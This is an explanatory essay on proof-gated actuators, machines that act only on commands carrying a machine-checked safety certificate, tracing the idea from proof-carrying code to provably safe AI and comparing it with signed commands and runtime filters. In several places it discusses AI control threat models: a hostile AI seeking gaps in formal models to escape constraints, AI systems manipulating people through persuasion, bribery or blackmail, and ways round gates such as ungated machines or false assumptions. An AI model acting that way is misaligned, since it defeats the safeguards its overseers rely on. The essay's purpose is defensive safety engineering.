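# Proof-gated actuators: devices that act only on certified commands

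## What a proof-gated device is and where the idea comes from

A proof-gated device is a machine that carries out an instruction only after checking an accompanying certificate that the action is safe. "Safe" means that the action complies with a safety specification, a precise statement of the conditions that the machine's behavior must satisfy. The machine could be a robot arm, a drone, a machine tool or a DNA synthesizer. Most of the people who have argued for such devices are computer scientists who expect AI systems to control more and more machinery, and who doubt that anyone can vouch for those systems by inspecting them. The gate only limits which commands have a physical effect, so it doesn't require anyone to understand the system that issues them.

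### One command, from controller to motor

Suppose a cart is moving at 2 m/s along a straight rail 10 meters long, toward a wall at the far end. Its brakes can slow it at 4 m/s², and it receives a new command every 0.1 seconds.

In an ordinary cart, sensors measure position and speed and send the readings to the controller, the software or AI system that decides what the machine should do. The controller picks a command, such as "accelerate at 1 m/s² for the next tenth of a second", and sends it to the motor. The motor is the actuator, the part of the machine that acts on the world. Nothing checks the command on the way, so the motor carries it out even if the controller has a bug or an intruder has taken it over.

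A proof-gated cart adds a checker, a small program or circuit between the controller and the motor. The manufacturer, or perhaps a regulator, has already written the specification, which is that the cart must never touch the wall. The controller sends each command with a certificate. From the specification, the command and the latest readings, the checker works out the obligation, the exact statement that must be true for this command. For the cart, the obligation is an inequality between its speed and the distance left. If the certificate proves the obligation, the checker passes the command to the motor. Otherwise the checker blocks it, and the cart does whatever its designers chose for that case, such as braking. The controller can try again with a better certificate or a gentler command.

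The checker, rather than the controller, forms the proof obligation, because a controller that chose its own statement could send a valid proof of something irrelevant.

### Finding an argument and checking one

The arrangement makes sense only if checking a certificate is much easier than producing one, as it often is. One example is the claim that 8,633 has a divisor between 2 and 90. Someone who has only the claim must search for the divisor, and trying the prime numbers in order takes 24 divisions. Someone who also has the pair 89 and 97 can check the claim with a single multiplication. The pair's source and the sender's honesty don't matter, because a false pair such as 87 and 99 gives 8,613 and fails. With numbers several hundred digits long, the search can be infeasible with every known method on ordinary computers, while the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second.

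A bad pair leaves the claim that 8,633 has such a divisor unsupported, but does not disprove it. Similarly, a proof-gated device will refuse some safe commands because the controller failed to find a proof.

Like the pair of factors, a formal proof is much harder to find than to check. A proof in a formal language is a string of symbols in which each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length, so finding a proof requires searching an enormous space, while checking one means reading it through once. They cite a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language that can express most of mathematics. Its running time is proportional to the length of the proof. A very long proof still takes a while to check, and the controller has to find it first. The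 cart's controller has only a tenth of a second before the next command is due.

The short checker matters for trust as well as speed. The trusted base of a system is the set of parts that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold. The proof-gated cart's controller is not in the trusted base, so the owner can retrain it, or replace it with one bought from a stranger, without reopening the safety case. The trusted base does include the checker, the specification, the description of how the cart moves, the sensors, and the wiring that makes the checker the only route to the motor. If a sensor places the cart two meters farther from the wall than it is, the checker can accept a command that drives the cart into the wall, because the proof is valid for the reported position.

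### History of the proposal

The idea that a machine should test its actions against stated constraints is older than the idea of demanding a proof. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, of the University of Washington, asked what it would take to implement something like Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being. They extended a planning program so that its user could name conditions that no action in a plan could disturb, and the planner had to repair or abandon any plan that violated one. But the planner did its own checking, so anyone who relied on the result had to trust the planner.

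The idea of separating the two jobs came from research on operating systems. The kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware, sometimes runs user-written code because code runs faster inside the kernel. A faulty program running there can corrupt the whole machine. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the user submit the program with a formal proof that it obeys the kernel's published safety policy. The kernel checks the proof before loading the program. Necula and Lee called the program and its proof, packaged together, proof-carrying code.

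One of their illustrations involves a table in which each user has an entry of two words, a tag and a piece of data. A user's program may read both words, but it may overwrite the data only if the tag is not zero. With *r* as the address of the entry and the data word 8 bytes further on, the kernel guarantees that

readable(*r*) ∧ readable(*r*+8) ∧ (tag(*r*) ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(*r*+8)).

A fixed procedure then turns the program's instructions into a logical condition. An instruction that writes to the data word adds the requirement writable(*r*+8). If the program writes without checking the tag, its author has to prove writable(*r*+8) outright, which is impossible because it does not follow from the guarantee. If the program writes only after checking that the tag is nonzero, the author has to prove only that a nonzero tag implies writable(*r*+8), which is already part of the guarantee.

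A year later, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* presented the general scheme and set out the theory in more detail. The producer and the recipient both compute the condition from the program. The producer then proves it, and the recipient uses its own copy to check that the proof is of the right condition. If someone tampers with the program or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe. The recipient has to trust only the checking algorithm and the soundness of its own safety policy.

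Necula and Lee found that a kernel could load a network packet filter, a small program that picks out the traffic an application wants, and check its proof in 1 to 3 milliseconds. The kernel did this only once per filter, and the filters then ran faster than those made safe by the other methods they compared. They generated the proofs for these filters, which contain no loops, fully automatically, but they considered automating proof generation in general one of the most serious obstacles to practical use.

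Applying the same idea to machinery instead of programs changes two things. A packet filter needs only one check before it can run any number of times, but a cart that receives a command every 0.1 seconds may need a fresh certificate for each one as conditions change. Proofs about the cart also describe its position and speed, which can be known only through instruments, while a kernel controls the memory that its proofs describe.

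Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, recognized the second difficulty. He wanted designers of autonomous systems to prove, within formal models of the hardware and software, that a system would run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably under specified conditions and improve itself only in ways that preserved these constraints. As a general fallback, he suggested automatic shutdown if any measured feature of the environment went outside tight bounds. But he warned that theorems are only as good as the models behind them, and that a system with a motive to escape its constraints would look for states in which the model is wrong. He also wrote that physical systems allow only probabilistic guarantees, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory. His proposal did not include a gate that checked each command.

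Tegmark and Omohundro took that step ten years later. Their central term is "provable contract", a formal set of rules for a physical action, enforced by secure hardware that checks compliance before the action happens. They call physical hardware governed by such a contract "provably compliant hardware". Their examples are drones, robots, manufacturing centers and GPUs (the processors on which most AI systems run), and elsewhere they add DNA synthesis machines and the equipment that makes GPUs. They illustrate the idea with a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it by drone. With provable contracts in place, neither the DNA synthesizer nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety.

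Their definition is looser than strict proof-gating. A provable contract may accept cryptographic signatures as well as proofs, so a drone that only verified its operator's signature could qualify. They also did not claim to know how to build the hardware. Their list of open problems includes finding a "rigorous yet practically useful formalism" for it and extending formal methods to physical parts such as locks and motors. They do argue that proof is the only path to controllable AI, but that is a separate claim and rests on its own premises.

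In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It divides the task into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a checkable certificate that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper covers a broader range of guarantees than the 2023 paper, from strict proofs to weaker forms of assurance.

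Omohundro gave the plainest statement of the gate in *Regulating AGI* (2025). A participant proposes an action and attaches a proof, and the contract executes the action if and only if the proof passes the check. The rules and proofs would be written in a language such as Lean, which mathematicians already use to write proofs that a computer can verify. Omohundro conceded that AI systems were only beginning to be able to produce such proofs.

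### What exists today

A brief search of preprints and the open web in autumn 2026 found no built machine that requires a machine-checked proof of safety for each physical command. The search was too short to rule one out, especially in industrial or military equipment, whose makers publish little. It did find several systems that have some of what such a machine would need.

The most complete gate guards software. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent must attach a Lean proof to every operation it requests, such as a payment or a hotel booking. A program called the Airlock writes the statement to be proved, checks the agent's proof and only then performs the operation. In the main example, a travel agent's AI may commit at most 2,000 euros, fees included, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.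 When it tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the travel agent a commission, the statement it must prove is false, so no proof can pass the check, and the Airlock does not need to detect the motive. Users must still trust the proof checker, the Airlock's own software and the descriptions of what each tool does in the world.

Their argument for this design begins with a vehicle. Saying that a car must not crash is much easier than listing in advance every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering would lead to a crash. If each action requires a proof, the designer doesn't need that list. The operations in their examples, however, are payments, bookings and document handling, none of which drives a motor. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) is a related proposal in which an agent's actions would carry short cryptographic certificates that a verifier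 can check without repeating the agent's computation.

Most work on physical machines instead has the device judge each command unaided, as a runtime filter does. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (2023) describes a line-following rover. A module in a protected part of the rover's computer tracks its position and compares each command with a table of valid ones. If the rover has drifted left, only a move to the right is valid. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) gives a similar design for robots on the Moon whose planner is an AI model. An irreversible action starts only after physical measurements have confirmed all its preconditions, regardless of the planner's output. The controller supplies no argument in either design. Certified Control, a research design for self-driving cars, comes closer, because the controller must send evidence from its sensors to a small monitor.

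The closest anyone has come to building a proof-gated actuator may be the office doors of the Grey system at Carnegie Mellon University. To open a door, a smartphone must prove to a small computer beside it that the phone's owner has the right to enter. The computer then releases an ordinary electric door strike. The premises of the proof are digitally signed statements. If Alice has signed a statement delegating to Bob the authority to open her door, Bob's phone can combine it with the door's policy to prove that the door should open for him. In *Device-enabled authorization in the grey system*, Bauer, Garriss and colleagues (2005) reported that they were equipping more than 65 doors on two floors. In *Grey*, Bauer later reported about 30 daily users.

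A certificate is data, so anyone can copy it. This was a problem for Grey, as it is for any gate of this kind, because without further precautions someone with a signed permission to open a door once could open it as often as they liked. In *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*, Bowers, Bauer and colleagues solved this by naming in each limited-use credential a third party that counts its uses and must consent to each new one.

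Grey's proof establishes that Bob may open the door, but not whether anyone is standing behind it. The deployment yielded some evidence about how people react to a device that refuses them. In *Smart Phones*, Vega (2009) summarizes a study of 19 users, one of whom went from 28 requests to 7 after a single lockout.

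## The argument for demanding a proof, premise by premise

A gate that refuses every unproven command will refuse some safe ones, so its advocates need a reason to prefer it to testing, human supervision or better-behaved AI. Tegmark and Omohundro offer one that comes down to five premises:

1. AI does physical harm only through actions in the world.
2. A sufficiently capable adversary will find and exploit any flaw.
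3. No intelligence, however great, can prove a false statement.
4. Proofs are cheap to check.
5. If a safety property has no proof, there is a way to violate it.

If nobody can prove that a DNA synthesizer is safe, there is some way to make it do harm, and a capable adversary will find it. If there is a proof, the synthesizer cannot be made to do harm. The owner can rely on the proof even if the adversary wrote it, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. Since harm requires an action, the check belongs in front of the actuator. The conclusion is that dangerous devices should act only on commands that arrive with a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then protect the GPUs that run AI systems and the factories that make them.

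They also want the AI systems to be programs with proofs attached, and expect such programs will generally not be neural networks. The case for gated devices doesn't depend on this, since even an inscrutable system can submit a proof about a single action.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that a machine could also be safe without anyone having written down the proof. They still want the proof written and checked, because people would otherwise have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate.

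### Harmful actions and capable adversaries

The premise that AI does harm only through actions is almost trivially true, provided that speech counts as an action. An AI system could persuade a laboratory worker to mix something by hand, and no gate on a machine would stop that. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery and blackmail, which is one reason they want to move control of nuclear weapons into secure hardware.

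There will also be machines without gates. On the online forum LessWrong, one commenter suggested that a hostile AI could build its own factories underground or off the planet. Omohundro replied that his long-term designs require all AI systems to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and that the period before then is the riskiest. So the premise gives a good reason to gate dangerous devices, but doing so doesn't protect against devices that have no gates.

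Omohundro supports the claim that adversaries find flaws with examples from computer chips. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until bits in neighboring rows flip, which can expose cryptographic keys. Manufacturers have added defenses, and attackers have found ways around them. In the discussion of a project list that Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) published in *Provably Safe AI*, he also cites Sinkclose, a flaw in AMD processors going back to 2006 that became public only in August 2024.

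Sinkclose also shows that a serious flaw can stay out of public view for about 18 years. The claim that a future AI would find every flaw is a forecast, and Tegmark and Omohundro say only that it is "very likely".

This premise is a problem for proofs too. Chip designers reason about memory as a grid of ones and zeros, where reading one row can't change another. Rowhammer works because this description leaves out the electrical behavior of the cells, the kind of gap Omohundro warned about in 2013.

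### Proving falsehoods and checking proofs

No one, however intelligent, can derive a false conclusion from true assumptions by valid steps. But a valid proof can reach a false conclusion if an assumption is false. The cart from the previous section moves at 2 m/s and its brakes slow it at 4 m/s², so it needs 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 meters to stop. A controller can therefore prove that the cart can stop before a wall 0.75 meters away. If the rail is wet and the brakes manage only 2 m/s², the cart needs 1 meter and hits the wall. The proof is still valid, but it applies only if the brakes deliver 4 m/s². Contradictory assumptions are worse, since every statement follows from them, including "this command is safe".

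A commenter with experience of provable security, the branch of cryptography that proves schemes secure, said that after decades of work, cryptographers still often publish proofs that contain mistakes and security definitions that miss something. A machine checker would catch the mistaken proofs but not the bad definitions. According to *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), a proof of software correctness shows that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

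The least disputed premise is that checking a proof takes little computation. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that checks need not slow a computer down, because an operating system could remember which programs it has already checked. That works for programs but helps much less with a moving machine, which may need a new proof for each command.

Finding the proofs takes far more work than checking them, but it is getting easier. Splitting a problem shortens the search. If each step of a proof offered two choices, a search for a 40-step proof would face 2⁴⁰ candidates, about 1.1 trillion. Guessing the halfway point correctly would leave two searches of 2²⁰ candidates each, about 2.1 million in all. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped in 2023 that language models would supply these intermediate goals. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes formal methods as within practical reach, which they were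 not five years earlier. It mentions AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by proving theorems in Lean.

### What Gödel's completeness theorem contributes

The argument depends on the claim that an unproven safety property has a violation, which is the most technical of the five premises. Without it, a safe machine might have no proof, and demanding one would rule the machine out for no reason.

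Tegmark and Omohundro appeal to a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1929. Axioms are statements taken as given, and they usually leave many possibilities open. For example, the axioms "the cart is on the rail" and "the cart is moving" allow many positions and speeds. Gödel showed that any statement that holds in every possibility the axioms allow has a finite proof from those axioms. (The result applies to axioms in first-order logic, the standard formal language for mathematics.) So if a statement has no proof, it must fail in at least one possibility the axioms allow.

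His better-known incompleteness theorem doesn't contradict this. It concerns statements that are true of the ordinary whole numbers but can't be proved from a given list of axioms. Those axioms also allow stranger number systems, and the unprovable statement is false in one of them. An attacker couldn't use a violation of that kind, because no real machine runs for a "number" of steps larger than every ordinary number. Tegmark and Omohundro avoid the problem by pointing out that even the largest computer has only finitely many states.

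With finitely many states, a simple procedure gives the same result without Gödel. Suppose the cart's position is recorded to the nearest centimeter and its speed to the nearest centimeter per second, with a top speed of 2 m/s. That gives 1,001 positions and 201 speeds, or 201,201 states. The procedure starts from the cart's initial state, lists every state that an allowed command could lead to, and repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear. If the list contains a state in which the cart touches the wall, the commands that led there are a way to crash it. If it doesn't, the finished list is a proof that the cart never touches the wall. Every safety property of a finite description therefore has either a proof or a violation.

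The result applies only to the description of the cart, so it may not hold if the brakes have worn since the description was written. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize this gap, and they list as an open problem how to bound the error from approximating a physical system as a computation.

A proof may also exist but take too long to find. A controller with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no one can check them one by one. A clever proof can avoid this, but finding one isn't always possible or quick. In 2023 engineers reported that a computer took 7.5 hours to prove a division circuit correct, even after they had split the problem into parts. That delay is acceptable for a circuit that is designed once, but a device that needs a proof for each command would have to refuse a safe command if its proof came too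 late.

Omohundro's answer is to build systems that are easy to prove things about. He holds that an AI that can't supply a proof "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". A commenter on *Provably Safe AI* thought this rule would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it covered every dangerous application.

Finally, a violation may exist that nobody can bring about in practice. Consider a door that opens to a secret code of 256 random bits. The statement "nobody without the code can open this door" cannot be proved, because a lucky guess would open it. But there are about 10⁷⁷ codes, and an attacker who tried a billion billion of them each second would need vastly longer than the age of the universe. The door is therefore secure in practice despite the logical flaw. Tegmark and Omohundro need to allow for such cases, because their own secure hardware relies on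 cryptographic keys. They call for methods to prove that bad outcomes have a probability below a stated limit, which suits the door much better than a claim of impossibility.

### Proofs about physical machines

Andrew Dickson argued against expecting such guarantees for physical systems in a 2024 LessWrong post. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, he reasoned, and no one has a complete set of symbolic rules for the physical world, so we can at best hope for guarantees about rough approximations of a machine's behavior over short periods.

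Dickson gave the example of Perseverance, the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that part of the landing computer's design was free of certain errors. Nobody proved that the rover would land safely, or that a transistor wouldn't fail on the way down. He cited an analysis in which programming and software faults made up about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

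Omohundro replied with the example of bridges. About 5 million exist, many have stood for centuries, and engineers confidently build new ones by following design rules and tables of material properties. An AI could design a bridge and attach a proof that it had followed the rules. Another commenter objected that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could obey all the rules and exploit whatever they left out.

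I find this objection hard to answer.

Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would probably fail against a powerful adversary. He proposed specifying a class of adversaries and proving that nothing they can do causes a failure. This requires someone to write down everything such an adversary could do.

A similar exchange followed about the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and struck it. A commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. Proving this from basic physics is hopeless, while proving it from a circuit diagram is trivial because power sources on circuit diagrams never fail. Omohundro conceded that no one can prevent physical failures in general, and said the aim is to bound their probability and limit the damage. Tegmark (2023) had a stronger aim in a talk also titled *Provably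 Safe AI*, where he wanted harm to be impossible according to the laws of physics.

The best existing example in the thread was ACAS X, an aircraft collision-warning system that researchers partly verified in 2015. Another commenter noted that the proof covers only part of the problem and assumes that the planes respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. So formal proof can already contribute to the safety of a physical system, if its users accept such assumptions.

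The critics' case is strongest in biology. Dickson argued that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effect on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

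Omohundro answered that he doesn't expect a synthesizer to determine which sequences are harmful. It could instead require a digital signature from a body that had judged the sequence safe, and the proof would establish that the machine never runs without that signature. This device is much more practical, but its safety depends on the judgment of the people who sign.

Dickson also asked how a buyer would know that a machine matches the one described in the proof. It could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and checking might require taking it apart. Omohundro's designs include sensors that detect tampering and erase the device's cryptographic keys. The sensors would help against tampering after manufacture, but a buyer would still have to trust the factory or inspect its work.

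Hatfield-Dodds objects to the word "guarantee". He thinks safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around a machine, and he would use formal proofs alongside testing and experiment. One suggestion from the LessWrong discussions is to call a machine safe "modulo assumptions", meaning that it is safe if a stated list of assumptions holds. Omohundro's statements are compatible with this. He wrote that any formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers, and he wants manufacturers of self-driving cars to supply machine-checkable certificates backed by formal models of each level of the system. Listing the assumptions shows an inspector what to examine, though it doesn't establish that they are true.

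### The unpickable lock

One of the fourteen projects in *Provably Safe AI* would test much of this dispute in practice. Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed a mechanical lock with a proof that no one can open it by mechanical picking. A lock is small and has few parts, and many experts would be eager to defeat it. Omohundro suggested separating the part that senses the key's shape from the part that checks it, because ordinary locks do both at once and lockpickers exploit this.

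The definition of "picking" caused difficulty immediately. One commenter asked whether it would cover a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and electronically adjustable cuts. If the definition leaves that device out, the proof could be correct and the device could still open the lock.

Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that it would fail in design, manufacture or use. A co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, apparently Goldhaber, accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, there is no formally verified design or fewer than three consistent copies of the lock exist. Otherwise, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick the lock, and they may study the design beforehand. The lock must allow at least a thousand different keys.

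In a later, undated comment, the man who took the bet put his chances of winning below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work. The thread records no settlement, and the first deadline is still a few months away.

If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, we will learn little about whether such a lock is possible, though his win would be evidence against the hope that people would readily take up even a small, well-defined project of this kind. We would learn much more if someone built and verified a lock and it was then picked, because the method of picking would show which assumption had failed.

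### Which premises survive

The two premises about proof itself need almost no revision. A correct checker will not accept an invalid proof from anyone, and checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one. The premise that harm requires action also holds, as long as action includes acting through persuaded people and ungated machines.

The premise about adversaries is still a reason for caution, though not a certainty, and it applies equally to the assumptions behind a proof. The completeness argument holds for a finite formal description, where every safety property either can be proved or is violated. It doesn't show that a violation in the description can happen in the machine, or that the machine can do only what the description allows.

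These weaker premises still support proof-gating for some devices. With a gate in place, an adversary who takes over the controller must still find a false assumption or a way around the check to do harm. A safety proof for a cart on a rail needs few assumptions, and engineers can measure most of them. A proof that a DNA synthesizer's products are harmless would need assumptions about most of human biology, and would be worth very little. The premises don't establish that proof is the only path to safety, because the 256-bit door is secure for all practical purposes without a proof that no one can defeat it.

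## Signed commands, filtered commands and proven commands compared

Most machines that check their commands do so without proofs. Many check a cryptographic signature, which shows who sent the command. Others have a runtime filter, which uses the machine's own readings to determine whether the command is safe. A proof-gated device requires the sender to supply a certificate showing that the command is safe, and checks that certificate before acting.

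The cart from the opening section shows how much the results of these checks can differ. Suppose it is now 9.3 meters along its 10-meter rail, still moving at 2 m/s, when the controller sends the command "accelerate at 1 m/s² for 0.1 seconds". The cart is safe when the command arrives, because it needs 0.5 meters to stop and has 0.7. After the command it would be at 9.3 + 0.2 + 0.005 = 9.505 meters, moving at 2.1 m/s. It would then need 2.1²/(2 × 4) = 0.551 meters to stop, which would take it to 10.056 meters. Even with full braking, it would hit the wall at about 0.7 m/s.

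### Signatures and shared keys

Many small drones exchange messages with their ground stations in a format called MAVLink. Version 2 has an optional signing feature that adds 13 bytes to each message. As MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* explains, the drone and the ground station share a secret key of 32 bytes, and the sender computes

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + message + link number + timestamp).

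SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a string of 256 bits, and changing any part of the data changes the string unpredictably. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the results. An intruder who changes "land" to "climb" cannot compute the new signature without the key. Guessing is also impractical, since there are about 281 trillion possible signatures and trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 8,900 years.

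Strictly speaking, this is a message authentication code, not a digital signature. A digital signature is made with a private key and checked with a separate public key, so someone who has only the public key can check signatures but cannot produce them. With a shared key, anyone who can check a command can also forge one, and the drone cannot determine which keyholder sent a command.

The timestamp stops an intruder without the key from resending a genuine command recorded earlier. It counts 10-microsecond steps since the start of 2015 and must increase with every message from the same sender on the same link. The drone discards a message if its timestamp is older than the previous one's or more than a minute behind the drone's own clock.

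The scheme also depends on where the key is kept. PX4, a widely used drone autopilot, stores it in a file on the SD card. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* warns that anyone who can reach the card can read the key, or turn signing off by removing the card. Without a key on board, the drone accepts every message, whatever its settings. The card also stores the time, but most owners turn a drone off by pulling out the battery, so the stored time is usually from when someone last set the key. After a restart, the drone could accept a recorded command until its clock catches up.

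PX4 ships with signing turned off. NVD's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, reports that, as a result, anyone with access to an unsigned link can send any message, including one that opens an interactive command line on the drone. The entry gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

Cars have a similar mechanism for messages between their onboard computers. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, calls it SecOC. In AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024), each protected message carries an authentication code, and the sender can include a counter, called a freshness value, that guards against replay. Messages inside a car are short, so one standard profile sends only 24 bits of the code and 8 bits of the counter. A random guess at the code succeeds about once in 16.8 million attempts.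 The mechanism can only show that nobody changed a value on the way, although the specification's introduction says that received data "has the correct value". If the sending computer miscalculates a brake pressure, the wrong value still arrives with a valid code.

Electricity and water companies control remote equipment with a protocol called DNP3. A control center, the master, sends orders to field devices called outstations, such as those that operate circuit breakers in a substation. *DNP3 Secure Authentication v5* (2011) requires outstations to treat every order that changes an output as critical. The outstation holds the order and sends back a challenge containing random data. It acts only after the master replies with a code computed from the challenge, the order and a shared key. A recorded reply won't work later because the next challenge will be different. To save bandwidth, the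 master may instead send the code with the order, using data from the latest challenge.

The standard addresses spoofing, modification, replay, and eavesdropping on the exchange of keys. It is also meant to stop other software on the master's computer from using the link without permission. Its list of threats does not include an intruder who controls the master itself.

Version 5 gave each person using the master a separate key, so that the outstation could tell who had sent an order and limit that person to certain functions. But *Authentication of individual users in DNP3 Secure Authentication* (blytkerchan, 2019) explains that the master had to know every user's key to open a session for that user. The master could therefore impersonate any user without their knowledge. The committee in charge of the protocol decided to drop the feature from the next version.

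The main limit of command authorization for a machine under AI control is that a valid signature doesn't show that a command is safe. The cart's controller legitimately holds the key. If an intruder takes over the controller, or the AI model inside it makes a mistake, it signs the order to accelerate like any other. The authentication code is correct and the timestamp is fresh, so the cart passes the order to the motor and hits the wall.

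Restricting what each keyholder may do helps a little. The owner could forbid this controller from accelerating near the wall, but to enforce that rule, the cart would have to know its position and filter commands based on it.

Signatures are still worth having. They need no description of the machine or its surroundings, so the same 13 bytes can protect a command to any part of any drone. They also let an owner stop a stranger from driving the cart gently up and down the rail, even though such driving breaks no safety rule.

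### Proofs of permission

Signatures can also serve as premises in a proof. Andrew Appel and Edward Felten proposed this in 1999 under the name proof-carrying authentication. The basic formula of their logic is "A says F", where A is a person or a key and F is a statement. If F carries a valid signature made with A's key, one can conclude that A says F. Other rules describe how authority passes from one person to another.

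The office doors of the Grey system at Carnegie Mellon worked this way. In simplified form, when Bob uses Alice's delegation to open her door, his phone sends the following proof:

1. Alice's signature on the delegation shows that Alice says Bob may open the door on her behalf.
2. Bob's signature on his request shows that Bob says the door should open.
3. By the rule for delegation, Alice says the door should open.
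4. The door's policy is to open when Alice says so, and therefore the door should open.

An ordinary access list would be enough for one door and two people, but Appel and Felten had large organizations in mind, where departments define their own groups, roles and delegation rules. They chose a logic general enough to express all of these. In a logic that general, no program can decide for every possible request whether the rules allow it. They therefore made the requester find the proof, so that the machine guarding the resource only has to check it.

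Grey is therefore a physical device with a real proof gate, but its proofs concern only permission. If the cart used the same logic, its controller would prove that the owner had authorized it to drive. That proof would be valid at 9.3 meters, but the cart would still crash.

### Filters that work out safety for themselves

A runtime filter receives no argument from the controller. It needs a model of the machine and a method for deciding whether a command is safe according to that model. Two common methods are shielding and control barrier functions.

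Shielding suits machines that designers can describe with a limited number of states. Alshiekh and colleagues applied it in 2018 to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and may try something dangerous along the way. Before the machine runs, a computer works out which commands are safe in each state. For the cart, it could use the grid of 201,201 positions and speeds from the previous section:

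1. Mark every state in which the cart touches the wall.
2. Mark every state in which each available command might lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until it marks nothing new.

From every unmarked state, at least one command is certain to keep the cart among the unmarked states, and the shield lets through only such commands. Because the grid rounds positions and speeds, the calculation has to account for every state in which the cart might end up. The finished table stores one bit for each combination of state and command. With nine possible accelerations, this comes to about 226 kilobytes, and lookups are almost instant.

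In the cart's current state, the table rules out accelerating. A shield can run after the controller and replace an unsafe command with a safe one, or run before it and give it only the safe commands to choose from. Either way, the guarantee holds even for an untrained controller, provided the model is correct.

The table grows quickly as the machine gets more complex. A six-joint robot arm has 10²⁴ states if the designer distinguishes 100 positions and 100 speeds for each joint, which is too many to store in a table. Researchers have since extended shielding to continuous states and actions, which requires other methods of analysis.

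Control barrier functions replace the table with a formula. Roboticists, among them Aaron Ames, developed the version now in common use during the 2010s. The designer chooses a function *h* that measures how much room the machine has left before it can no longer stay safe. For the cart at position *x* and speed *v*, a natural choice is the distance that would remain after full braking:

*h* = 10 − *x* − *v*²/8.

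At 9.3 meters and 2 m/s, *h* is 0.2 meters. The filter allows a command only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*,

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes under the command and γ is a positive number that the designer picks. The inequality lets the remaining room shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out. If the inequality always holds, *h* never falls faster than an exponential curve that approaches zero without reaching it, so the cart never uses up its last bit of room. A function qualifies as a control barrier function if every safe state has at least one available command that satisfies the inequality. The cart passes this test, because full braking keeps *h* constant.

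For a commanded acceleration *u*, the rate of change of *h* is −*v*(1 + *u*/4). The inequality then becomes a simple limit on the command:

*u* ≤ 4(γ*h*/*v* − 1).

With γ = 5 per second, the limit in the cart's present state is 4(0.5 − 1) = −2 m/s². Filters of this type usually send the motor the permitted command closest to the one requested, so the cart brakes at 2 m/s² instead of accelerating at the requested 1 m/s².

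The choice of γ matters more than it might seem. With γ = 20 the limit rises to 4 m/s², so the filter passes the command to accelerate and the cart crashes. The theorem isn't at fault. It assumes that the inequality holds at every instant, whereas the cart checks it only every 0.1 seconds and keeps the same acceleration in between. A filter for this cart should look at the end of the step and require that

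*h*(next) ≥ (1 − 0.1γ) × *h*(now), with γ below 10.

With γ = 5, at least 0.1 meters of room must remain. Accelerating would leave −0.056 meters, so it fails. Braking at 2 m/s² would leave 0.105 meters, so it passes.

Someone also has to find *h*. For a cart, this takes a line of school physics. For a walking robot or a drone carrying a swinging load, finding a good *h* can be a research project, and a poor one makes the filter block many harmless movements.

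### What changes when the sender must supply the argument

With a proof gate on the cart, the controller would have to prove that the cart can still stop before the wall after accelerating. This is false in the cart's model, since 10.056 is more than 10, so no valid proof exists. The filter and the proof gate give the same result here, but the proof gate can also refuse a true claim.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* shows this with a small table of powers. Each column contains a base, an exponent, a result and a pointer to the column from which the result follows. One column correctly gives 2² = 4, but the checker rejects the table because the column it points to, which should contain 2¹ = 2, is missing. A program that calculated 2² would have accepted the result. Likewise, checking that an action complies with a rule is different from checking that it comes with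 evidence of compliance.

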